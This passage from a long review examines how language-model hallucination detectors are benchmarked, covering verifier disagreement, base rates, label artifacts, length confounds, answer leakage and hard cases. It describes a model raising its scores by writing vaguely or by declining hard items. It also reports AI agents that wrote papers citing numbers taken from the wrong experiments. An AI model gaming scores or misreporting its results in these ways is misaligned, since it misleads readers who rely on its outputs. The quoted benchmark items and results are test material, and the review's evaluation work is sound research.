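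MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported by any of this evidence, and GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Their agreement was moderate on the quoted comments, with a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the unused comments, kappa was only 0.09.

If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are correct, MiniCheck has a recall of 79% but a precision of 30%. If MiniCheck's verdicts are correct, GPT-4o-mini has a recall of 30% and a precision of 79%. The true rate of unsupported claims could also fall outside the range of 8.7% to 31.1%, because both verifiers can wrongly flag a claim or miss the same unsupported one.

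Knowing a verifier's accuracy on a benchmark does not solve the problem. The share of claims it flags is π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate, which gives

π = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

Goyal and colleagues cite a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck on a standard benchmark, which means that its recall is 54.8 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of the Reddit claims. If the same gap holds there, 34% of the claims are unsupported if its false positive rate is 10%, but only 7% if the rate is 25%. The benchmark figure may also be unreliable, because Seo, Han and colleagues found ambiguous and wrong labels in 14 datasets, 11 of which are part of that benchmark.

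This uncertainty also affects the precision of any other detector used on the same text. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 would have a precision of 50% if GPT-4o-mini's unsupported rate is right and 76% if MiniCheck's is. Comparisons between topics may be more reliable, since answers about finance had the highest unsupported rate under both verifiers.

### Can a model hide in vagueness?

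The case for leaving out uncheckable claims is strongest for opinions. Counting uncheckable claims as hallucinated would penalise a story for being fiction, and counting them as supported would give a model credit for empty praise. Either choice also adds test items that a detector cannot get right through skill.

The objection is that a model can then improve its score by being vague. Suppose a biography makes ten specific claims, five of them false, and the model replaces four of the false ones with remarks too vague to check.

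| Vague claims count as | Factual precision before | Factual precision after |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 50% | 90% |
| Left out | 50% | 83% |
| Unsupported | 50% | 50% |

If the vague claims were left out, F1@K, which also rewards the number of supported claims, would rise from 0.33 to 0.38 at K = 20. Some of this improvement is deserved, because a vague remark about someone's childhood misleads readers less than a false birth date. But the biography still has only five supported facts. Reporting both that number and the number of claims left out would show that the model had become less wrong but no more informative.

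Leaving out claims that have lost their context is harder to justify, because the original text may contain what is missing, and the checker should first try to restore it. Claimify does this where it can, but it discards a whole sentence if any part remains ambiguous. A false date in the sentence about Ryo Taniguchi would go unchecked, and a model trained on the resulting scores could be rewarded for writing ambiguously.

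The text a detector is used on will include uncheckable claims, however a benchmark treats them. Researchers can exclude these claims from recall and the false positive rate but still report how often the detector flags them, which doesn't require deciding whether they are true. A detector that flags most opinions will annoy its users even if its false positive rate on checkable claims is low.

Excluding claims is hardest to justify when their only problem is missing evidence, because they may be the specific, risky claims that a detector needs to catch. Six links into *LLMpedia*, 43% of the claims are unverifiable, and leaving them out gives a false rate of 1.8% for the rest. The rate for all the claims could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are false. It would be safer to report that range and then have people search more widely for evidence on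 a random sample of the unverifiable claims, which could narrow it.

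## How much of the reported progress comes from the test sets?

A new detector can outscore an older one because it finds hallucinations better or because the test set rewards something else. Besides the treatment of uncheckable claims, scores depend on where the hallucinated answers come from, how researchers label them, and what text the detector sees. When researchers changed these choices and re-tested published detectors, AUROC often fell by 0.1 to 0.3 and some methods dropped to chance, though one simple method from 2023 has held up well in several re-tests. Nobody has measured how much of the field's overall progress these choices explain.

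### Base rates in published test sets

HaluEval is a widely used test set whose creators told ChatGPT to write answers that sound plausible but are false. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a sample of HaluEval with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) argue in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* that errors produced on request for a test set may differ from those that users encounter. They built their own test set, AuthenHallu, from real conversations that people had with 25 models in 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, left out topics such as story writing and coding, and picked 400 typical examples. Annotators found a hallucination in 163 of them.

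The last column of the table gives the F1 of a program that flags everything, calculated from the base rate.

| Test set | Unit scored | Errors | Hallucinated | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, sample | Answer | Planted | 50% | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, reference answers | Answer | Supplied with the test | 50% | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, in *HalluScan* | Answer | Natural | 93% | 0.96 |
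| Natural Questions, in *HalluScan* | Answer | Natural | 74% | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge, in *HalluScan* | Answer | Natural | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| RAGTruth, two Llama models, by task | Answer | Natural | 22% to 88% | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| AuthenHallu | Reply | Natural | 31.4% | 0.48 |
| AuthenHallu | Conversation | Natural | 40.8% | 0.58 |

The same questions can produce very different base rates of wrong answers. TruthfulQA comes with right and wrong reference answers, and a test that uses one of each per question has a base rate of 50%. When four small models answered 50 of its questions for *HalluScan*, 93% of their answers were wrong.

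The hallucination rate also depends on whether conversations or replies are counted. In AuthenHallu, the 163 conversations with hallucinations contain 251 hallucinated replies, because 88 of them have two. The definition of hallucination is also broad. It includes 85 replies that conflict with the user's request, for example by describing amphetamines when the user asked how to make them. Only 157 replies, or 19.6% of all replies in the dataset, contradict known facts.

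These differences make it misleading to compare scores across test sets. The detectors in *HalluScan* had an average F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.82 on Natural Questions, while the best of six language models acting as judges scored only 0.64 on AuthenHallu. But a program that flags everything would have scored 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions, so the *HalluScan* detectors did worse on average than this trivial baseline. The best judge on AuthenHallu beat the same baseline by 0.16.

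A perfect score on AuthenHallu is also unrealistic. Three people independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and when Ren and colleagues scored each person's labels against another's, the average F1 was 0.74. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes are probably cases that people would disagree about.

AUROC scores can't be compared across these sets either, because the items differ. In *HalluScan*, the same detector scored 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

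### A best score that rests on five answers

The highest AUROC that *HalluScan* reports for any detector on any of its three test sets is 0.932, for Self-Consistency on ARC-Challenge. Self-Consistency checks the consistency of five answers to each question. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice school science questions, and the four models got 195 of 200 right. The AUROC therefore depends on how the detector ranked five wrong answers.

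One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, wrote all five wrong answers. On its answers alone, the detector's AUROC was 0.778. The 200 answers form 5 × 195 = 975 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and SmolLM2 wrote both answers in only 225 of them. The AUROCs on SmolLM2's answers and on all 200 answers imply that the detector ranked about 98% of the other 750 pairs correctly. It could rank those pairs correctly just by giving higher suspicion scores to SmolLM2's answers than to the other three models' answers.

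The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.883 to 0.976 for the AUROC, calculated by resampling the same answers. Resampling cannot show how the detector would handle errors unlike the five among them. If the models had made one more error, and the detector had ranked it no better than chance, the AUROC would have been 0.86, below the interval.

A high base rate causes the same problem in reverse. The highest AUROC for a single model was 0.915, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA. Across all the models, only 14 of the 200 TruthfulQA answers were right, an average of three or four per model, so this AUROC probably depends on a handful of correct answers.

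### Labels from shared words

Many researchers label answers automatically by comparing them with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines a common way to do this, ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and calculates

ROUGE-L = 2 × words in that sequence / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

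Researchers often treat any answer that scores below 0.3 as hallucinated. In the paper's example, a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so the score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15, and the correct reply counts as a hallucination. When the reference is "24 episodes", the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

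Under the formula, if the reference is a single word, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3, whether or not it is correct. A detector can therefore do well by flagging long answers.

The study had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three sets, and labelled the answers with both ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, the hallucination rate was 92.2% under ROUGE-L and 61.0% under the judge. If the judge's labels are right, at least a third of the answers labelled as hallucinated under ROUGE-L were correct.

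The next table shows how the AUROC of several detectors changed on those answers. EigenScore measures how much a model's hidden states vary between repeated answers, and eRank measures how many independent directions the hidden states spread over.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
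| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE-L labels, counting words beats every real detector in the table. Semantic entropy moves from last place to first when the judge's labels replace ROUGE-L's. Perplexity's score falls by 31% from its original value, but the paper reports a fall of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new score.

This was the largest drop among the established detectors. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama's results for perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01 with the judge's labels, but eRank fell from 0.765 to 0.638. The problem was worse for Mistral partly because ROUGE-L rejected many more of its correct answers. The gap between the ROUGE-L and judge labels generally narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers.

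The judge also makes mistakes. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that favoured cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. Of the answers the judge called hallucinated, 74% really were, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. Both percentages would probably be higher in a random sample.

### Can answer length replace a detector?

Answer length remains a useful clue to hallucination even with the judge's labels. *The Illusion of Progress* compares established detectors with three measures of length: the number of tokens in the answer, the average over ten answers to the same question, and how much those ten lengths vary. The comparison uses AUROCs averaged over the three question sets, with example answers in the prompt.

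| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Length measures come close to the complex methods and beat some of them. But semantic entropy beats all three length measures on both models, and the best length measure differs between models. A developer who had chosen variation in length after seeing Llama's results would have done badly on Mistral.

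Some detectors may be measuring answer length indirectly. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Its signal still has some value, since wrong answers did tend to be longer, but a paper that introduces such a method should show that it provides information beyond a word count.

The study counts refusals, such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question", as hallucinations, which may also have raised the scores of the length measures. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals make up about 27% of its answers counted as hallucinations on that dataset. A refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer, so a detector can catch it by length without detecting any false statement.

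### Correct answers in the prompt

Good labels don't help if the detector has access to the correct answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods, mostly on Llama-3.3-70B, with samples from six datasets. In four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the prompt already contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, and the model doesn't write its own. A detector that uses the model's hidden states can then learn which wording goes with which label, without learning whether the model could have answered correctly on its own.

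To find out how much the wording reveals, they built a baseline that never runs the language model. It turns each text into a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measures the similarity between the lists:

score = cos(hallucinated answer, reference answer).

This baseline had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of the baseline's.

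The baseline is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. As printed, the formula gives both answers to a question the same score, so the code presumably compares each answer with the reference. If so, the baseline works by looking up the correct answer. This shows that the label is available in the prompt, but not that any particular detector uses it.

A re-run of their own detector, DRIFT, a classifier trained on how the model's hidden states change between layers, is more direct evidence. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the original HaluEval prompts and 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers. Some of that drop may be because the re-run also replaced planted errors with natural ones, which could be harder to detect.

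The paper's headline figure, an inflation of up to 0.43, is less well supported. The closest match in its tables is a difference of 0.431 on MedHallu between DRIFT alone and a combination of four methods, one of which relies on the supplied answers. This difference compares two detectors on the same prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the answers.

The next table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA, from 2023, is a simple classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token. Activation variance, another of the paper's methods, trains a classifier on how much the hidden states vary across ten answers. MIND trains on labels derived from the model's uncertainty, PRISM adds a prompt about truthfulness, and SelfCheckGPT checks repeated answers for contradictions.

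| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that SAPLMA and DRIFT are the only methods that reliably survive. Over twelve models, both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions whose answers they describe as freely written by models. The text baseline scored 0.77 there, however, so the wording may give away part of the label on HaluBench too. (Elsewhere the paper says that the baseline is at chance on this set.)

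Most of the other methods scored near chance even on HaluEval, where the prompt contained the answer, so this leak can't explain any high scores they got in other papers. Those scores may have been helped by other features of the test sets, or the versions tested here may have worked less well than the originals.

The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which would make them no better than guessing, but its own table lists 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for PRISM. It also gives two conflicting HaluEval scores for a method that learns from deliberately corrupted answers, 0.54 in the main table and 0.97 in the table meant to verify the high scores. The finding that prompts can leak answers is still convincing, but these conflicts leave the exact size of the effect uncertain.

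### Do detectors work on other datasets?

If a detector has learned a general sign of hallucination, it should work on data from another source. Dubanowska and colleagues, who showed that task type alone predicts many of the labels in RAGTruth, tested this by training classifiers on LLaMA-2 7B's hidden states using RAGTruth and applying them to SQuAD. ReDeEP needs no training, but its settings must be tuned to a dataset.

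| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |

Every detector fell almost to chance. Results were little better between tasks within RAGTruth, where a logistic regression trained on one task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56. ReDeEP's settings also transferred badly in one direction, from RAGTruth to a dataset called Dolly. Its AUROC on Dolly for LLaMA-3 8B was 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

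A change in base rate can explain a fall in F1, though not these falls in AUROC. In *HalluScan*, thresholds chosen on TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.85 on that set but 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have given 0.96 and 0.05, so this result is weak evidence about whether the detectors themselves transfer.

DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval, but only 0.31, well below chance, when trained on RAGTruth. A developer who used the RAGTruth-trained version on new text would have done better by reversing its verdicts, but could not have known this without labels for that text.

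One possible reason is that a classifier learns some feature that happens to accompany false statements in its training data. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they added negations to the test sentences. The datasets may also define hallucination differently. A classifier trained on RAGTruth to detect departures from a source may not help find false answers that a model gives from memory.

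### What should a benchmark include?

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend five checks for detectors that use hidden states:

1. Compare the detector with trivial rules, such as flagging one type of task.
2. Compare it with a simple linear classifier on the same hidden states.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another.
4. Check that its verdicts obey basic logic, such as reversing when a statement is negated.
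5. Ask it to mark which part of the answer is wrong.

The first check would have revealed the length effect, and the third would have revealed the failure to transfer. None of the five checks accounts for wrong labels, which can distort all their results.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, ACL 2026) lists the properties that a hallucination benchmark should have and reports that no existing benchmark has them all. It identifies two gaps as the largest. Few benchmarks test answers that draw on long retrieved documents, partly because long texts are hard for people to annotate. None supplies realistic label errors, although developers often have to train and test detectors on imperfect labels.

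The TRIVIA+ benchmark has long documents and careful human labels. It also includes three sets of labels with deliberate errors, which are more likely on some items than on others. Label errors made detectors worse. Simply asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with popular specialised detectors.

The dependence on the item is important. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, that a share b of those labelled correct are really hallucinated, and that these errors are random. Then

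measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.78. Random label errors like these lower the measured AUROC of any detector that is better than chance.

ROUGE-L's errors had the opposite effect. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, at least 34% of ROUGE-L's "hallucinated" labels were wrong by the judge's standard. If those errors had been random, perplexity's score would have fallen from 0.584 to 0.56 or less. Instead, it rose to 0.852 because the errors fell mainly on longer answers, and perplexity can also track length. A benchmark that tests only the effect of random label errors would miss this kind of inflation.

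### What defenders can reply

Some of these faults come from how researchers use a test set, not from the set itself. RAGTruth's creators reported results separately for each task, as Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge, and later papers pooled them. HaluEval's planted answers would also be harder to identify if researchers showed the detector one answer at a time, though *The Illusion of Progress* notes that the hallucinated answers tend to be longer.

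The strongest counterevidence is that several detectors that look useless on RAGTruth in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results did much better in a more careful test, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *OpenHalDet* ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The models wrote their own answers, and every detector scored the same answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled them using the reference answers, and refusals were left out.

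| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu | AUROC on RAGTruth, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| MIND | 0.51 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.61 to 0.71 |

One likely reason is that the answers in the two columns came from different models. RAGTruth's expert labels are for answers by earlier models, so in the first column Llama-3.3-70B was apparently processing another model's text. Its hidden states may not reflect whether the model that wrote the answer was uncertain. A detector for a model's own output should be tested on that output, so the second column is the more relevant test.

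The mix of tasks could also explain some of the difference. Flagging every data-to-text answer scored 0.71 on RAGTruth for LLaMA-2 7B, so SAPLMA's 0.70 to 0.78 would be much less impressive if Li and colleagues pooled the three tasks. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and questions. If it contained no data-to-text answers, the detectors they tested could not have used that shortcut.

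Developers can also reply that they don't need a universal detector. A hospital could label a few thousand of its own chatbot's answers and train a classifier on those. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. They trained and tested SAPLMA on separate parts of the same dataset, and its AUROC averaged 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering and 0.86 to 0.93 on tasks where a model calls software tools, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries. Some of these scores may come from question-side shortcuts, and the hospital would need new labels whenever its chatbot or its patients' questions changed much.

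These replies support the claim that hidden states contain useful information about hallucinations, but they give weaker support to the claim that detectors have improved. On HaluBench, DRIFT beat SAPLMA, a method from 2023, by only 0.004 on Llama-3.3-70B and tied with it over twelve models. In Li and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, the newer MIND beat SAPLMA for both Qwen models and lost to it for both Llama models. On question answering, each method was ahead on two of the four models.

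## Do detectors still work on hard and consequential claims?

Even when a test has good labels and uses answers that the models wrote themselves, its score averages over every kind of error. Users care more about errors that are hard to spot or harmful to miss. A claim can be hard because detectors disagree about it, because the error is close to the truth, or because a mistake would do harm, and a claim that is hard in one of these ways may not be hard in the others. For example, a tenfold overdose could kill a patient but is easy to notice, while detectors may disagree about a summary that slightly misreports a football match, where the error would do little harm.

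### Summaries that divide detectors

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* to focus on summaries that detectors disagree about. They started with short passages that ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had summarised. They ran five popular detectors on the summaries and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten. After they removed noisy passages, 750 summaries of 75 passages remained.

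Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the parts of each summary that the passage didn't support. They labelled a part "benign" if it was still true or sensible, "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about it, and "unwanted" if it was a clear hallucination that wasn't benign. Bao and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains anything unwanted or questionable. Their figures for each model imply a base rate of 67%. Counting only unwanted parts would lower it to 57%, and counting all three kinds would raise it to 77%.

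The last two rows of the table are calculated from the 67% base rate.

| Detector | Helped choose the summaries? | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, using GPT-4o | GPT-4o did | 62.3% | 57.1 |
| o1-mini | No | 61.2% | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 56.2% | 39.9 |
| MiniCheck, best version | No | 55.2% | 55.2 |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 52.9% | 37.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 52.0% | 33.0 |
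| True-NLI | Yes | 51.0% | 28.5 |
| Flag everything | – | 50% | 40 |
| Flag nothing | – | 50% | 25 |

Most of these detectors erred mainly by missing hallucinations. GPT-4o's two scores imply that it caught only about 16% of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims before checking it, caught about 47% and wrongly flagged about 22%. For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had accepted, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of the misses.

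The way Bao and colleagues chose the summaries explains part of the poor performance. If they had chosen summaries on which two detectors disagreed, exactly one detector would be right about each summary, so the two balanced accuracies would average 50%, however good the detectors are elsewhere. With five detectors the limit is looser, because between one and four of them are right about each disputed summary, but they still can't all score well. This limit doesn't apply to MiniCheck, which wasn't used to choose the summaries. Its three versions still scored only 50% to 55%, so the summaries seem to be hard for other detectors too.

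They were hard for people as well. In the first round, agreement between annotators on some batches was no better than chance, and it rose substantially only after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. The detectors also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best models.

### Errors close to the truth

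A test set can also grade false answers by how convincing they are. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with 10,000 questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a set based on medical research papers. Qwen2.5-14B wrote a false answer to each question, similar in length to the correct one. Three other models then saw both answers and picked the one that looked more accurate. A false answer counted as hard if it fooled all three, medium if it fooled two, and easy if it fooled one. If repeated attempts fooled none of them, the researchers kept the attempt most similar to the correct answer and graded it easy.

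The table shows F1 for models that judged one answer at a time. In the last column, the models also received the medical text behind the correct answer.

| Model | Helped set the tiers? | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Wrote the false answers | 0.773 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.722 |
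| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.758 |

Every model in the table does much worse on the hard tier. If half of the answers in each tier are false, flagging every answer would score 0.67, which is better than GPT-4o's 0.625 on the hard tier. The three models used to set the tiers were bound to find the hard tier difficult, and their scores fall by 0.33 to 0.35 from the easy tier to the hard one. But Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o were not used to set the tiers, and their scores fall by 0.31 and 0.22. Most of the difficulty therefore carries over to other models.

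It is less clear that the difficulty comes from false claims. Answers that misinterpret the question make up 76% of the dataset. In the paper's example, the question is whether high doses of vitamin C improve survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function, which is true but irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B had the most difficulty with incomplete answers, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" in reply to a question about how penicillin treats a sore throat. It detected 54% of these, compared with 77% of answers with fabricated evidence. Pandit and colleagues conclude that omissions are harder to detect than fabrications. However, fabricated evidence makes up only 0.5% of the dataset, and a detector that checks claims one by one would be right to accept the sentence about penicillin.

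Models can also score higher by skipping hard cases. When Pandit and colleagues allowed "not sure" as a reply, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but the model gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on financial text and found that it inserted memorised figures into its summaries. Given a passage stating that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142%, its summary gave revenue of "USD 1.3 billion" and growth of 13%. Li and Liu graded errors by their surface form. They searched for them with a program that matches patterns of words and numbers, and two annotators checked a sample of its results.

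| Kind of error | Example | Errors the program missed | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 0.88 |
| Invented amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 0.66 |
| Unsupported claim without a figure | "maintained stable debt levels" | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 0.45 |

This program would seem nearly perfect if it were tested only on currency amounts. But the 46.6% probably overstates the share of invented amounts it missed. Of those 34 misses, 32 came from summaries of passages that gave no absolute amounts. The trained models nearly always invented a currency amount in such summaries, so many of the "missed" figures may be the "3.3 billion" inside a "USD 3.3 billion" that the program had already flagged. The figure for claims without numbers is more informative, but it comes from only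 35 errors, and Li and Liu left out the 40 cases on which the annotators disagreed. It also comes from a pattern matcher, and a language model might do better on a phrase like "stable debt levels" because it can compare the phrase's meaning with the source.

### Confident mistakes about real people

Errors in Scientist QA are hard to detect for a different reason: the model can be confident in them. This test comes from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* and has 2,925 questions. Each gives a description that fits two similar scientists, then a fact that rules one out. In the paper's example, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the fact is that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may answer "Einstein" anyway because it associates him so strongly with relativity.

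Models often make these mistakes about facts they know. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist 24% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly.

Six detectors that had no outside evidence did poorly on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.528 for semantic entropy to 0.657 for SAPLMA, the hidden-state classifier whose results on RAGTruth varied widely between tests. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples, so it can't detect the error when the model keeps choosing the same wrong scientist.

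MiniCheck scored 0.987 when it could compare the full profiles of both scientists. The researchers caution that this score isn't directly comparable with those of the other detectors, which never saw the profiles. The profiles also make the original question easy. When the models received them before answering, six of the eight model settings made no errors. MiniCheck's score shows that the right evidence can expose these mistakes, but a checker in real use would first have to find that evidence.

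### Names, dates and citations in long answers

Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on errors that occur naturally in long answers, which is closer to everyday use. They asked for as many specific details as possible and scored only the entities, so the generic words between them can't raise the scores.

The next table compares their probes with semantic entropy on answers from Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains general factual questions, and HealthBench contains medical ones that the researchers kept out of training. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while training a LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers. The recall figures are for a false positive rate of 10%.

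| Detector | LongFact, AUROC | LongFact, recall | HealthBench, AUROC | HealthBench, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The gain is largest on the medical questions, where the LoRA probe catches almost three times as many hallucinated entities as semantic entropy at the same false alarm rate. This is good evidence that a detector can work on specific claims and not just distinguish them from generic ones. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

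Even the best probe misses more than a quarter of the hallucinated entities. If 5% of the entities in a medical answer were hallucinated, about 27% of those the probe flagged would be hallucinations, compared with 12% for semantic entropy. The probes did worse on text from larger models, so the results may not hold for today's best systems. The labeller also marked entities as hallucinated after failing to find enough information about them, so some true but obscure details may be mislabelled.

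Obeso and colleagues identify a more basic limit, which is that many errors state a false relationship between real things. If a model credits a real paper to the wrong scientist, both the paper and the scientist exist, so there may be no invented entity to flag.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Numbers can be wrong in the same way. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examined papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments. The agents had saved their result files, so the researchers could check where each reported number came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that a file gave that number for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 were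 not in the files at all.

One paper reported a relative error of 0.045, but that number was the standard deviation from another experiment. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a time of 1.57 seconds. Checking whether a number appears anywhere in the files can't catch such errors. On two samples, that check accepted 87% and 95% of the untraceable numbers.

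A language model did better but still missed many untraceable numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 received the passage from the paper, the three best-matching entries in the files and the written guide the human annotators had used. It recognised 150 of the 158 traceable numbers (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, all 19 of them real numbers from the wrong place.

As a hallucination detector, it therefore has a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of 5%. In the next table, these rates stay fixed and only the share of untraceable numbers changes.

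| Untraceable numbers | Accuracy | Accepted numbers that are traceable | Untraceable numbers that it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 73% | 36% |
| 25% (the labelled sample) | 87% | 89% | 36% |
| 10% | 92% | 96% | 36% |
| 2% | 94% | 99% | 36% |

The verifier accepts more than a third of untraceable numbers, but it can still look excellent on a paper that has few of them. If 2% of the paper's numbers are untraceable, a reader who checked the accepted numbers would find 99% of them sound, almost entirely because 98% were sound before the verifier checked any. The estimated 3.2% error rate among accepted claims in the cardiology study can be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

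Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that uses no language model. It finds every entry in the files that matches a number and compares the words around the two:

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words around the matching entry. A sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matches an entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, well above the threshold of 0.12. The checker then changes the last digits of the number to make up to ten decoys, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than nearly all of them, or all of them when there are ten.

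This checker accepted only 7 of the 53 untraceable numbers, but it also accepted only 78 of the 158 traceable ones. Treating every number it didn't accept as an error would flag about half of the traceable numbers. The two methods work better together. On 129 numbers not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

The sample has a higher share of certified numbers than the papers as a whole, so the 25% is not an estimate for all agent-written papers. Claude also saw only entries that the checker's search had selected. It might do better with access to all the files, or worse if it had to find the right entries itself.

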